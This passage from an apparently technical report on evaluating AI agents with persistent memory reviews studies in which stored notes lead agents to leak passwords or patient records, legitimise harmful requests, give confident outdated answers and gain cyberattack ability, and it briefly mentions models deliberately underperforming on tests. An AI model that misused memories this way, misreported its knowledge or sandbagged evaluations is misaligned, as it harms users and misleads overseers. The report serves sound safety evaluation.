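The rate q is 12/40, or 0.30. But the agent gave 15 unsafe replies with notes and 8 without, so the notes raised its overall violation rate by only 17.5 percentage points. This difference is smaller than q because q doesn't count the five probes on which the agent was safe only with notes. An evaluator should report both figures, since q measures how often notes cause a violation and the difference shows whether the agent is safer without them.

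Probes can also land in the first row by chance. If an agent gives an unsafe reply 20% of the time regardless of its notes, only the reply with notes will be unsafe in 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of pairs. Tracing the reply's content to the notes is meant to exclude these cases, so errors in the tracing will make the rate less accurate.

### Results for eight memory designs

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested eight memory designs on inputs that included no attacks. They used the Enron emails and two invented streams of about 4,000 interactions each. One stream was set in a medical practice with 13 overlapping patient stories, and the other in a university registrar's office over six semesters.

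The short-term memory design returns only the most recent items, and its rate stayed flat as the history grew, often between 0.1 and 0.2. Designs that keep old material and search all of it by meaning became less safe, reaching rates of about 0.3 to 0.5 on the invented streams. Rates on Enron were lower, at about 0.05 to 0.15, but they also tended to rise, and the designs ranked in the same order.

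The invented streams may exaggerate the problem because the researchers built opportunities for confusion into them. The registrar's office, for example, deals with both a Michael Johnson and a Michelle Johnston. Such a stream is useful for testing whether a memory design can mix people up, but the Enron rates are probably a better guide to how often this happens in an ordinary office.

The researchers also shuffled the histories. When they rearranged blocks of 50 interactions, the upward trend largely remained. When they shuffled every interaction separately, several designs still became less safe with exposure, although the rate fell substantially for MemTree, which arranges its memories in a tree. The content of the agents' memories therefore mattered more than the order in which they stored it. But shuffling reuses the same content, so it can't show how much the rate would differ in another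 office.

### How harmless notes lead to violations

In the researchers' office example, an assistant at a medical practice stores notes about one patient's diabetes treatment and her family's heart disease. Months later, another patient with diabetes asks about medication. The assistant searches its notes for similar material, finds the first patient's and uses them in its reply. Every note was accurate and had a legitimate purpose. The risk grows because a larger store is more likely to contain a similar patient, which would also explain why the risk stayed flat with short-term memory.

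Al-Tawaha and colleagues name summarising as a second cause. In one of their examples, two employees are promised severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 in separate emails. The memory system condenses these into a range for European staff, and the agent then tells a third employee to expect £20,000, which nobody has authorised.

The evidence that summarising generally makes agents less safe is weaker than the evidence about broad search. One of the designs with a large increase, long-term memory, returns only original text. Another, Generative Agents, writes summaries, but in the researchers' logs it mostly retrieved original observations. The effect of summarising alone is hard to isolate because there are only eight designs and they differ in many other ways.

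It helps to measure separately how often the search retrieves risky notes and how often the agent misuses them. The researchers built a monitor that predicts violations from the request and the retrieved notes, before the agent replies. It caught 97% of the violations in the medical practice and 98% in the registrar's office. Based on its other published scores, roughly half of its alarms in the medical practice and 60% in the registrar's office were false. A harness that withheld notes after every alarm would therefore often withhold notes the agent could have used safely.

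### Agents that keep notes in files

In the software example, an agent works on a developer's computer and keeps notes in plain text files. The developer asks it to write a script that checks whether a service is running, and the agent saves a note about the procedure. In a later session, the developer asks for the check again, and the agent follows its note and exposes a password.

To measure this, the researchers planted unique strings as fake passwords and tested agents on 20 everyday programming requests on two platforms, OpenClaw and SecLaw. Agents could read the passwords if a task required it. A program recorded a violation if one of the strings appeared in the agent's reply, in a file it wrote or in the log of its tool calls, so nobody had to judge what counts as unsafe.

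The researchers kept the agent's own note about the procedure the same and surrounded it with 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens of routine conversations with developers. Violation rates rose with the amount of text in all seven combinations of model and platform tested. The increase was largest for Claude Haiku 4.5 and smallest for Claude Opus 4.6. None of the agents pointed out that it was doing something unsafe.

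Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that a growing memory draws attention away from safety instructions, and that routine talk about configurations makes handling passwords seem normal. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations because the added text was both long and about configurations. A further test could add equally long conversations about something like page layout instead. If violations rose just as much, length would be the more likely cause.

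The researchers wrote the added text and put it into memory themselves. An agent that chooses its own notes might never accumulate 20,000 tokens of routine conversation. Fable 5, for instance, kept only ten files while playing *Pokémon*. The result is therefore most relevant to agents that save nearly everything.

### How precise the rates are

With 40 probes, a rate can be far from the true value. The Wilson method, which works better than the usual formula for small samples, gives a 95% interval of

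(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of probes and z is 1.96. For 12 violations in 40 probes, the interval runs from about 18% to 45%.

The tests of file-keeping agents used only 20 probes. GPT-5.4 committed 2 violations on OpenClaw (a rate of 0.10) and 6 on SecLaw (0.30). The intervals are about 3% to 30% and 15% to 52%, so the platforms may not differ. The increase in all seven combinations is stronger evidence that the added text had an effect. If it had no effect and each rate was equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all seven rising would be 1 in 128. But the combinations shared the same probes and added text, so their results are not independent.

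Using the same probes at every exposure makes a trend easier to detect. Suppose an agent has 4 violations in 40 probes after 200 interactions and 12 after 2,000. The confidence intervals for the two rates overlap. But if ten probes changed from safe to unsafe and only two changed the other way, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. Evaluators should therefore publish the result for each probe. They also need snapshots from several histories, as they do when measuring gains.

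The choice of probes also affects the rates. Al-Tawaha and colleagues used one set of randomly chosen harmless requests and a second set on which at least one memory design had failed in a pilot run. They warn that rates on the second set don't measure how often a deployed agent would cause a violation. They report the same upward trend at a lower level on the random set, which makes the direction of the trend more credible.

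Choosing probes because the agent failed them in the pilot may still make the rise in failures look steeper than it would be for ordinary requests. If the agent failed a probe because of something it stored at interaction 1,500, it will probably pass that probe in every earlier snapshot and fail it in later ones.

### Checking the judge

For the office agents, a language model judged whether each reply was unsafe. People checked 855 pairs of replies and agreed with the labels for memory-induced violations about 91% of the time. But they found only 81 such violations, so a judge that never reported any would also have agreed with them about 91% of the time.

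The actual judge found all 81 but wrongly reported another 80. In one false alarm, a student called Michael Johnson asked about his graduation, and the agent gave him information from his own record. The judge treated this as a leak of someone else's data.

The published rates are therefore upper bounds. If half the reported violations are false, as in the check, a reported rate of 0.4 means a true rate of 0.2. If the judge wrongly flags a constant 10% of the pairs without violations, the true rate is about 0.33. False alarms were most common for the registrar's office, at 42 of 252 pairs, and rarest for Enron, at 3 of 186. Much of the flat rate for short-term memory could be false alarms.

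Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors do not depend on how much an agent has stored, so they cannot explain the upward trend. That is plausible when the judge is too strict about routine office work. It is less certain when the judge mistakes one person for another, since a larger memory may return more records that are easy to confuse. Human labels on equal numbers of replies from early and late snapshots would settle this.

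The human labels don't depend on the judge. People labeled 83 of the 855 replies without memory (10%) as unsafe, compared with 177 of those with memory (21%). This supports the claim that memory makes the agents less safe, but not the claim that the problem grows with exposure. About a fifth of the violations with memory were contradictions, such as an outdated graduation date. Evaluators should report these separately from leaks of medical records, because a single rate gives both the same weight.

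### Personal memories and harmful requests

An agent's memories can also make it more willing to help with harmful requests. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces PS-Bench, which gives agents the same harmful requests with and without memories of ordinary conversations with a user. The memories are true and contain nothing harmful. The researchers tested five models, each with five memory systems, and used an automated detector to measure how often the agents gave harmful help.

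The average rate of harmful help rose in all 25 combinations, by between 15.8% and 243.7% of the rate without memory. These are relative increases, so they depend on the starting rate. The table includes the smallest and largest:

| Model and memory system | Without memory | With memory | Absolute rise | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Mem0 | 23.13% | 26.79% | 3.66 points | 15.8% |
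| GPT-4o-mini, A-Mem | 23.13% | 29.66% | 6.53 points | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, LDAgent | 8.63% | 15.28% | 6.65 points | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o, MemU | 14.50% | 29.33% | 14.83 points | 102.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, LDAgent | 9.00% | 30.93% | 21.93 points | 243.7% |

Memory adds about 65 harmful replies per thousand requests in the second row and about 67 in the third. The relative rise is much larger for Qwen3-8B only because its starting rate was lower. The absolute rise is more useful for estimating harm, while the relative rise shows how much of the original protection has been lost. Readers can calculate both if the evaluator reports the starting and final rates.

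Guo and colleagues call the proposed cause "intent legitimation", in which the agent finds a memory that makes a harmful request seem innocent. For example, a user's love of hiking might make a dangerous question about fire seem innocent. To test this, they added harmless conversations about one theme, such as money worries or loneliness, to users' histories. Harmful help from GPT-4o increased mainly when the theme matched the topic of the request, which extra text alone would not explain.

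The result suggests that safety may not decline simply because an agent remembers more. In the main experiments, the agents always received three memories, however many they had stored. A larger store could still be riskier because it covers more topics and is more likely to contain a memory that matches a given request. PS-Bench compares agents with and without memory, so it doesn't measure how risk changes as the store grows. Using its harmful requests as probes on snapshots of different ages would measure this.

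The PS-Bench results also suggest that summaries may be safer than more detailed memories, whereas Al-Tawaha and colleagues linked summaries to more violations. With four of the five models in PS-Bench, the smallest rise came from Mem0, which Guo and colleagues describe as storing more abstract memories than the other systems. Both findings could be right, since removing personal details might make a harmful request harder to excuse, while merging two people's details creates new errors. Neither study changed only the amount of summarising, so designers can't yet rely on either finding.

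The models in PS-Bench were well behind the best available by late 2026, and newer ones may resist this effect better. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 somewhat newer models on chat tasks with stored facts about a user. The median model failed on 53% of tasks where irrelevant memories could influence the answer, and on 97% of tasks where the memories could lead it to agree with the user's beliefs.

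These figures are not estimates of everyday failure rates, because the researchers searched for tasks that made models fail and counted a task as failed if any of a model's three answers was bad. If the three answers were independent and the tasks equally hard, a failure rate of about 22% per answer would produce the 53%. Pulipaka and colleagues also did not test agents that use tools.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), the success rate of harmful requests to a coding agent with tools rose from 0.6% to 20.6% after the agent had built up memories of its work. The study also found that particular incidents could trigger such changes. An evaluator who sees a sudden jump between two snapshots should therefore test the notes from the sessions in between and look for the entry that caused it.

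*MemEvoBench* (2026) tested nine models with misleading memories and unreliable tool results. Safety instructions in the prompt gave limited protection, and correcting the memories worked better. Attackers can also plant harmful entries in an agent's notes, but *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) cautions that existing studies do not establish how common such risks are in deployed systems.

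### Less safe behaviour and greater dangerous ability

None of these results shows that notes make an agent better at carrying out an attack. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish a system's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do). An agent that becomes more willing to help with a cyberattack may still be bad at it. Another agent might learn a lot about breaking into computers while helping a security researcher, and still refuse to help criminals.

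The share of harmful requests an agent completes depends on both. In this invented example, two agents start with the same record and reach the same result in different ways:

| | Attempts the request | Succeeds when it tries | Completes the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without notes | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Notes that weaken refusals | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Notes that improve skill and slightly weaken refusals | 15% | 80% | 12% |

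An evaluator who measured only completed requests could not tell the last two agents apart. They need different remedies, because better refusals would help most with the first agent, while the second would become much more dangerous if somebody bypassed its refusals.

To measure ability, the evaluator has to remove refusals as far as possible, for instance by using a version of the model without the usual safeguards. The gain from notes is the difference in success rate between copies with notes and copies without. To measure behaviour, the evaluator keeps the normal safeguards and counts unsafe actions, including attempts that fail. The frozen-notes protocol works for both measurements, but each needs its own set of probes.

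### Dangerous-capability tests do not yet cover notes

Two detailed risk assessments from 2026 report no test of whether an agent's own notes make it more capable of causing serious harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes its tests of cyberattack skills as separate trials and doesn't mention notes passing between them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes letting agents build up memory, but to test whether they learned unsafe shortcuts rather than whether they became more capable of harm.

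We can't conclude from these two documents that nobody runs such tests. OpenAI, Google or government testers may run them, and some results may be secret. *PersistBench* doesn't measure dangerous ability, and although it is available in Inspect Evals, a library of tests hosted on a UK government site, that isn't evidence that a government has used it.

CoBench, one of Anthropic's tests, gives the model an old copy of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents, and asks it to diagnose problems that engineers had already solved. The model therefore has background information similar to an established employee's. But people and ordinary software produced those records, so the test does not measure how much the model could gain from its own notes.

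Notes have much more room to raise scores on some cyber tests than on others. Mythos 5.1 wrote a full working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in 245 of 250 trials on known flaws in the Firefox browser. Notes could raise that success rate by at most 2 percentage points, though they might make the work faster. In a test that asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software, it earned the top score on only 17 targets, from a set of roughly 830 starting points. Notes could raise that score much more, but the targets come from 228 projects, so notes on one may not help with the next.

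ExploitBench looks like the best candidate for a test with notes. Its 41 flaws are all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, so what an agent learns about V8 from one flaw might help with another. Mythos 5.1 wrote full exploits in 222 of 410 runs, which leaves room for improvement. In half of those runs, the harness prompted the model to keep trying if it stopped early, but only within a single conversation, and this carried nothing over to the next flaw.

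An evaluator could let an agent work on 20 of the flaws, freeze its notes, and test copies of the agent on the other 21, with and without those notes. Swapping the two groups and repeating the process would reduce the effect of an easy group or an unusual history. A quick run beforehand, using notes written by a V8 expert, would show whether the full test is worth the effort.

As with other stored answers, the evaluator should test the notes with and without the saved exploits. The snapshots would need the same protection as the exploits.

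## Deciding how long to test and what the result permits

An evaluator who tests an agent with its notes has to decide how many sessions the agent should complete first. Results after two sessions are a poor guide to an agent that people have used for months, but running two hundred sessions is expensive and may put the agent in a state that few deployed agents ever reach.

Take an invented example. A developer has promised stronger safeguards for any agent that succeeds at 45% or more of a set of simulated cyberattacks. One agent improves as it builds up notes from security work:

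| Earlier sessions | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 32% | 41% | 45.5% | 48.9% |

The gap to 50% starts at 18 points and halves every five sessions, so success after k sessions is

P(k) = 50 − 18 × 2^(−k/5).

This reaches 45 when k = 5 × log₂(18/5), or about 9.2, so the agent crosses the threshold between the ninth and tenth sessions. The agent scores 13 points below the threshold on a memoryless test, so a developer who ran only that test would add no safeguards.

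### Choosing the exposure from the deployment

The longest exposure worth testing depends first on how long the notes last. If the operator erases them at the end of each project, no agent will have more experience than the longest project provides. The evaluator should also count only the work that is relevant to the ability being tested. If one session in five involves security and the others teach nothing useful for attacks, twenty sessions provide only about four sessions of relevant experience.

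| How the agent keeps notes | Relevant sessions, at most | Success | Reaches 45%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator erases them after every session | 0 | 32% | No |
| They last 20 sessions, one in five on security | 4 | 39.7% | No |
| They last for a security project of up to eight sessions | 8 | 44.1% | No, but only just |
| They last 20 sessions, all on security | 20 | 48.9% | Yes |
| Customers can upload notes | No limit | Depends on the notes | Possibly on day one |

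Agents that share a store of notes build up experience faster. Five agents that each work four sessions produce twenty sessions' worth of notes. Some of those notes will repeat each other, so the evaluator should test the shared store instead of adding up the sessions.

Who can edit the notes matters a great deal for safety. If a customer can load a file into the agent's memory, a new agent can start with notes from two hundred sessions that somebody else ran, so counting the new agent's own sessions gives no protection. The evaluator should test such an agent with the best notes a capable customer could supply.

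### When the gain comes at once

More experience does not always bring more improvement. *EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on household tasks in a simulator. At each step, the agent sees an image and picks from a list of actions, some of which are impossible at that moment. A basic task, such as putting a cup on a table, takes at least 6 steps. An advanced task takes at least 12, and the agent fails if it needs more than three extra steps.

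Before each advanced task, the agent practised on related basic tasks and kept either the full record of its practice or only a short summary of skills it had written. The researchers varied the number of practice tasks from zero to six, using the model Qwen3.8-Flash in two harnesses. Without practice, the agents completed 8% to 10% of the advanced tasks. With one practice task, they completed 28% to 40%. With more practice tasks, scores went up and down with no clear trend, in both harnesses and with both forms of memory.

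The agents may have levelled off because there was little more to learn. Each interaction with an object takes three steps, such as walking to a cup, looking at it and picking it up, and a single practice task can reveal that pattern. In the main experiment, practice cut the rate at which agents chose impossible actions by 13% to 20%. Much of the gain could therefore come from learning the simulator's rules, which an evaluator could explain to every copy of the agent.

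The experiment could also have missed a slower improvement. With 100 advanced tasks, a score of 35% has a 95% interval of about 9 points on either side, so a further rise of 5 points would be hard to detect. And six short tasks provide very little experience compared with months of work.

The harness and the form of memory affected results more than additional practice did. After two practice tasks in the Codex harness, GPT-5.6 Terra completed 52% of the advanced tasks with the full record and 26% with its own summary. In the Hermes harness the order reversed: it completed 16% with the full record and 34% with the summary. An evaluator with a limited budget might therefore learn more by testing a second harness than by adding a sixth practice task.

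### When the gain keeps growing

Scores were still rising at the end of the 12-hour runs in *EdgeBench*. Claude Opus 4.8 gained an average of 6.7 points between the second and fourth hours and 0.4 points between the tenth and twelfth. Each score is the best reached so far in a single run, so notes kept between sessions may produce a different curve.

The two patterns require different forecasts. If an agent learns everything useful from its first task, the result of one test soon afterwards stays accurate as long as the work and the notes stay the same. But a straight line through the first two scores can't be used to forecast later ones. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, it would run from about 9% to 34% after one task and pass 100% after four. If an agent improves slowly, every test understates its later ability, and the evaluator needs at least three exposures to see whether the improvement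 is slowing down.

If the developer in the example had tested only at zero and five sessions, and found 32% and 41%, three forecasts would fit those scores equally well. The agent might have levelled off at 41%, and so never reach the threshold. It might gain a steady 1.8 points per session and reach the threshold between the seventh and eighth sessions. Or the gap between its score and 50% might halve every five sessions, in which case it would take until the tenth session to reach the threshold.

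A third score, 45.5% after ten sessions, rules out the plateau and the straight line if the measurements are exact. It still leaves more than one possible curve. The formula

P(k) = 32 + 27k / (k + 10)

also gives 32%, 41% and 45.5%, and it crosses 45% between the same two sessions. However, it levels off at 59% instead of 50%. If the threshold were 52%, an agent on the original curve would never reach it, whereas an agent on this one would do so between the 28th and 29th session. At twenty sessions the curves are only 1.1 points apart, so few tests could distinguish them.

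Apart from the starting score, these two curves are special cases of two formulas that *EdgeBench* compared on its own data. Their typical errors were 0.404 and 0.390 points on a 100-point scale, so even roughly 38,000 hours of runs gave little reason to prefer either formula, though the two can imply very different ceilings.

Short forecasts worked much better. When the researchers fitted a curve to the first 6.5 hours and used it to predict scores up to the twelfth hour, the typical error was below 1 point for all five models. Those scores were averages over 134 tasks. On single tasks, agents often made no progress for hours and then improved suddenly, and the researchers warn that their formula can fail when one obstacle blocks all later progress. A cautious evaluator would forecast only averages over many tasks, and only up to about twice the exposure tested.

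### How uncertainty changes the decision

Real scores have errors. If each score in the example has a standard error of 3 points, the 95% interval after ten sessions runs from about 40% to 51%, so the test cannot show whether the agent has crossed the threshold.

The session in which the agent crosses 45% is even less certain, because its scores are rising fairly slowly by then. If every score is 3 points too low, the crossing comes between the fifth and sixth sessions, and if every score is 3 points too high, it comes between the fifteenth and sixteenth. More runs would narrow this range, but showing that a true score of 45.5% is above 45% would take about a hundred times as many.

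The developer therefore needs to decide in advance what to do when the result is unclear. One rule is to add safeguards only if the test shows that the agent is above 45%, but the agent could then work for dozens of sessions with a dangerous ability before the evidence became strong enough. The opposite rule is to add safeguards unless the test shows that the agent is below 45%.

Under a simple version of the stricter rule, the developer adds 1.645 standard errors, or 4.9 points, to each score and compares the total with the threshold. The total is 44.6% after four sessions and 45.9% after five, so the developer adds safeguards after the fifth session. If the agent follows the original curve, they come about five sessions early. If it has levelled off at 41%, they were never necessary. Adding them early or unnecessarily may be acceptable when they are a minor inconvenience and the possible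 harm is severe, but not when the risk is small.

The curve is also an average over copies with different histories. Suppose that, after five sessions, the copies' true success rates have a standard deviation of 6 points around the average of 41%. About a quarter of the copies would already be above the 45% threshold, which is around 250 agents for a developer with a thousand in use.

### Why reliability can fall after release

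The agent in the example only improves, but agents can also become less reliable as their notes grow. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgingBench, which tests this over 50 to 200 sessions. A program generates long series of conversations in six settings, such as software planning and project records. It includes facts in the conversations, then adds similar facts or changes the old ones. In the main experiments, the agent answers questions about the facts at ten points between sessions 8 and 50, and another program checks the answers.

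The researchers distinguish four causes of decline. An agent can lose details when it rewrites its notes. Similar entries can keep it from finding the right one, even though the right one is still stored. It can answer with an outdated value. An operation such as replacing the model can also damage sound notes. The table shows results for five of the ten memory designs, all with the model GPT-6 Luna.

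| Memory design | Facts lost from memory | Fall in accuracy on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with an old value | Extra facts lost after a model change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search of the raw conversations | 0% | 37 points | 54% | 0 points |
| MemoryOS | 0% | 22 points | 85% | 0 points |
| Notes the agent manages itself | 9% | 3 points | 6% | 18 points |
| Running summary | 56% | 21 points | 13% | 24 points |
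| Regular consolidation | 97% | 17 points | 4% | −1 point |

No design did best in every column. Systems that kept everything often returned outdated values, while consolidation tracked changes but lost almost everything else. Notes that the agent managed itself did well here, but their quality depended on the model. With the older GPT-4o mini, the same design lost 76% of the facts.

An agent without notes would know none of the planted facts, so these declines do not show that the agents would have done better without notes. An agent that recalls 60% of the facts at session 50 may still be much more useful than one without notes. The danger is that its users learned to trust it at session 8, when it recalled more.

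Users may not notice the change. When search failed, GPT-4o mini rarely answered "I don't know" and increasingly gave someone else's value. The researchers had asked for only a value, which discourages "I don't know" answers. Accuracy fell further when they replaced direct questions with requests that depended on a remembered fact, such as writing an email to "my gym". Most of the failed drafts still looked complete. Evaluators should therefore retest on a schedule with realistic tasks instead of waiting for complaints.

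If a retest finds a decline, two further runs can help locate the cause. In one, a program gives the agent the right entries from its own notes. In the other, the program gives it the original conversations that contained the facts. Suppose the agent answers 60% of questions correctly when it searches its notes itself, 75% with the right entries and 95% with the original conversations. Poor search accounts for about 15 points of the loss, poor note-writing for 20, and poor use of the information for the last 5.

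### When to test again

A result applies to the session counts the evaluator tested, plus at most a short forecast. When most of the improvement comes early, it makes sense to test at doubling session counts, such as 5, 10, 20 and 40. The next test should happen before the agent could plausibly reach the threshold score. To assess reliability, the evaluator should record dates as well as session counts, because a fact in the notes can go out of date while the agent is idle.

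An edit to the notes can quickly change how the agent behaves. After a small correction, the evaluator can rerun the probes that depend on the corrected note. After someone imports another agent's notes or reorganises the whole store, the evaluator should run all the probes, including those for unsafe behaviour. This takes much less time than the original test because it needs no new work sessions. If a program reorganises the notes every night, daily retests would be impractical, so the original test should include that program and the evaluator should test again when the program changes.

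The evaluator should test a new model with and without the old notes, and compare it with the old model using the same notes. In the example, suppose the new model succeeds 40% of the time without notes, and notes help it as much as they helped the old one. Starting with empty notes, it would cross the threshold between the second and third session. With useful notes from twenty sessions, it could start at about 57%.

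The evaluator should then repeat the test after the new model has maintained the notes for a while. Zhu and colleagues replaced the model at session 30 and checked the notes at session 50. With regular consolidation, agents switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to another model lost 64 percentage points more of their stored facts than agents that kept it. A newer model may be worse at maintaining notes. In runs without a replacement, Claude Haiku 5.5 lost 88% of the facts under the same design, compared with 30% for Haiku 4.5. The new model loses facts by rewriting the notes over many sessions, so a test on the day of the switch would probably miss most of the loss. Replacing the model hardly affected systems that store records and search them.

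Changes to the harness also call for a retest, even if they are as small as a new instruction to read the notes first.

### What the safety frameworks require

Many of the companies that build the most capable models have published frontier safety policies, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes as protocols for keeping the risks of advanced AI at an acceptable level. For agents that keep notes, it matters how hard these policies require a company to try to bring out a model's full ability, and what they require it to do if that ability grows after release.

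Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly released models. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, but the policy has no specific rule about bringing out a model's full ability and does not mention agents' notes.

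An earlier version, from October 2024, came closer to covering them. It required Anthropic to carry out a new assessment after six months of accumulated "post-training enhancements", which could arguably have included better use of notes. It also required tests to match the effort expected of potential attackers. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model write out its reasoning, but thought this was unlikely to have made it greatly underestimate its models.

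Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is more specific. The company aims to test models with suitable harnesses, computing power and "other augmentations", so that it also measures the systems people are likely to build with them. That wording could cover persistent notes, although the rules for assessing risk don't name them. Google DeepMind checks for important changes in ability when it finishes a round of further training, and monitors its models after release. An agent that improves through its notes gets no further training, so only the monitoring, or an assessment done for another reason, would be likely to catch the improvement.

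The framework also includes "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn the company that a model may reach a dangerous level before its next full assessment. An evaluator could set a similar threshold to allow for gains from notes. If notes could add 18 points in the example, the alert threshold for a test without memory would need to be 45 − 18 = 27%. The agent's score of 32% would trigger the alert before the first session.

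Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tests models during development and before release to measure the "full extent" of their abilities. If a model deliberately underperforms in tests, OpenAI has to find a way around the underperformance or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's abilities. According to the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company treats the result of any single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound. Evaluators should also treat the score of an agent tested without memory as a lower bound when notes could help it.

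In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the framework to a new model and judged the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks assuming it had "the right tools and access". The framework's rules may soon change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers should test their most capable models with tools and harnesses that match both the expected use and the resources likely attackers would have. A test that erases the notes an agent normally keeps would be hard to reconcile with that guidance. The code also calls for updated risk assessments when a model's abilities change materially,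 for example because it gains new tools. OpenAI (2026) has published a governance framework that explains how its practices fit the code.

These rules allow tests with notes, but a company could follow much of their wording and still run only tests without them. A useful amendment would state that persistent notes can raise an agent's ability. It would also require a new assessment when deployed agents have had more exposure than the company tested.

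### Cost, comparability and endless histories

Testing an agent that keeps notes takes a lot of work. Testing ten histories of the example agent at 5, 10 and 20 sessions requires 200 sessions. If each snapshot then attempts 100 simulated attacks, the test needs 3,000 attempts on top of the 1,000 for ten memoryless runs. Testing only once, after ten sessions, would reduce this to 100 sessions and 1,000 extra attempts. This shorter test would still show that the agent is close to the threshold, but not whether it is still improving.

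Testing the agent with notes written by an expert takes even fewer resources because no earlier sessions have to be run. If the agent scores only 38% with excellent notes, its own notes are unlikely to take it past 45%. If it scores 60%, it could develop the ability, and the developer can either run the longer test or add the safeguards immediately. The expert's notes give only a rough upper estimate, because the agent may discover something the expert doesn't know or save a working attack that the expert left out.

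A developer can also limit the agent's memory so that a short test is enough. If the harness erases the notes before they cover more than four sessions, the agent in the example stays below 40%, and even the stricter rule requires no new safeguards. But if the agent's ordinary work improved along the same curve, the limit would hold its average success to about 36% instead of letting it approach 50%. The limit also works only if the developer controls where the notes are stored, because a customer who builds a separate harness around the model can keep notes for as long as they like.

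Another objection is that scores with notes are hard to compare, because every agent writes different notes. The memoryless score is still the simplest common measure, and evaluators should keep reporting it. To include learning in the comparison, laboratories can give every agent the same published sequence of tasks and start each one with empty notes. The agents' notes will still differ, but those differences are part of what the test measures.

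Evaluators can't test every history an agent might have, just as they can't test every possible prompt. With prompts, they sample ordinary ones and search for dangerous ones. They can do the same with histories by drawing some from real logs and building others from the work most likely to teach the dangerous skill. For tests of behaviour, they should add histories with mistaken or planted notes. The result applies to agents with similar histories, and is weak evidence about an agent that has spent a year on different work.

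### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge whether a result applies to their own agents if the evaluator publishes:

- the model and harness versions, including the instructions about notes, the way the harness selects them and any limit on their size
- the deployment the test is meant to represent: how long notes last, who can edit or upload them, whether agents share them, and how much of the work repeats
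- the exposure in sessions, tasks and tokens, with a description of the earlier work and the feedback the agent received
- the scores with and without notes on the same tasks at each exposure, with their intervals and the limits on time and tokens
- the number of separate histories and the result of each one, so that readers can see the worst as well as the average
- any hints, expert-written notes or stored answers that the agent could use
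- whether the usual safeguards were active, and separate results for dangerous ability and unsafe behaviour
- the threshold, the rule for unclear results, and whether the evaluator chose both before seeing the scores
- every curve used for a forecast, and the largest exposure actually tested
- the changes that would make the result out of date, and the date or exposure at which the next test is due
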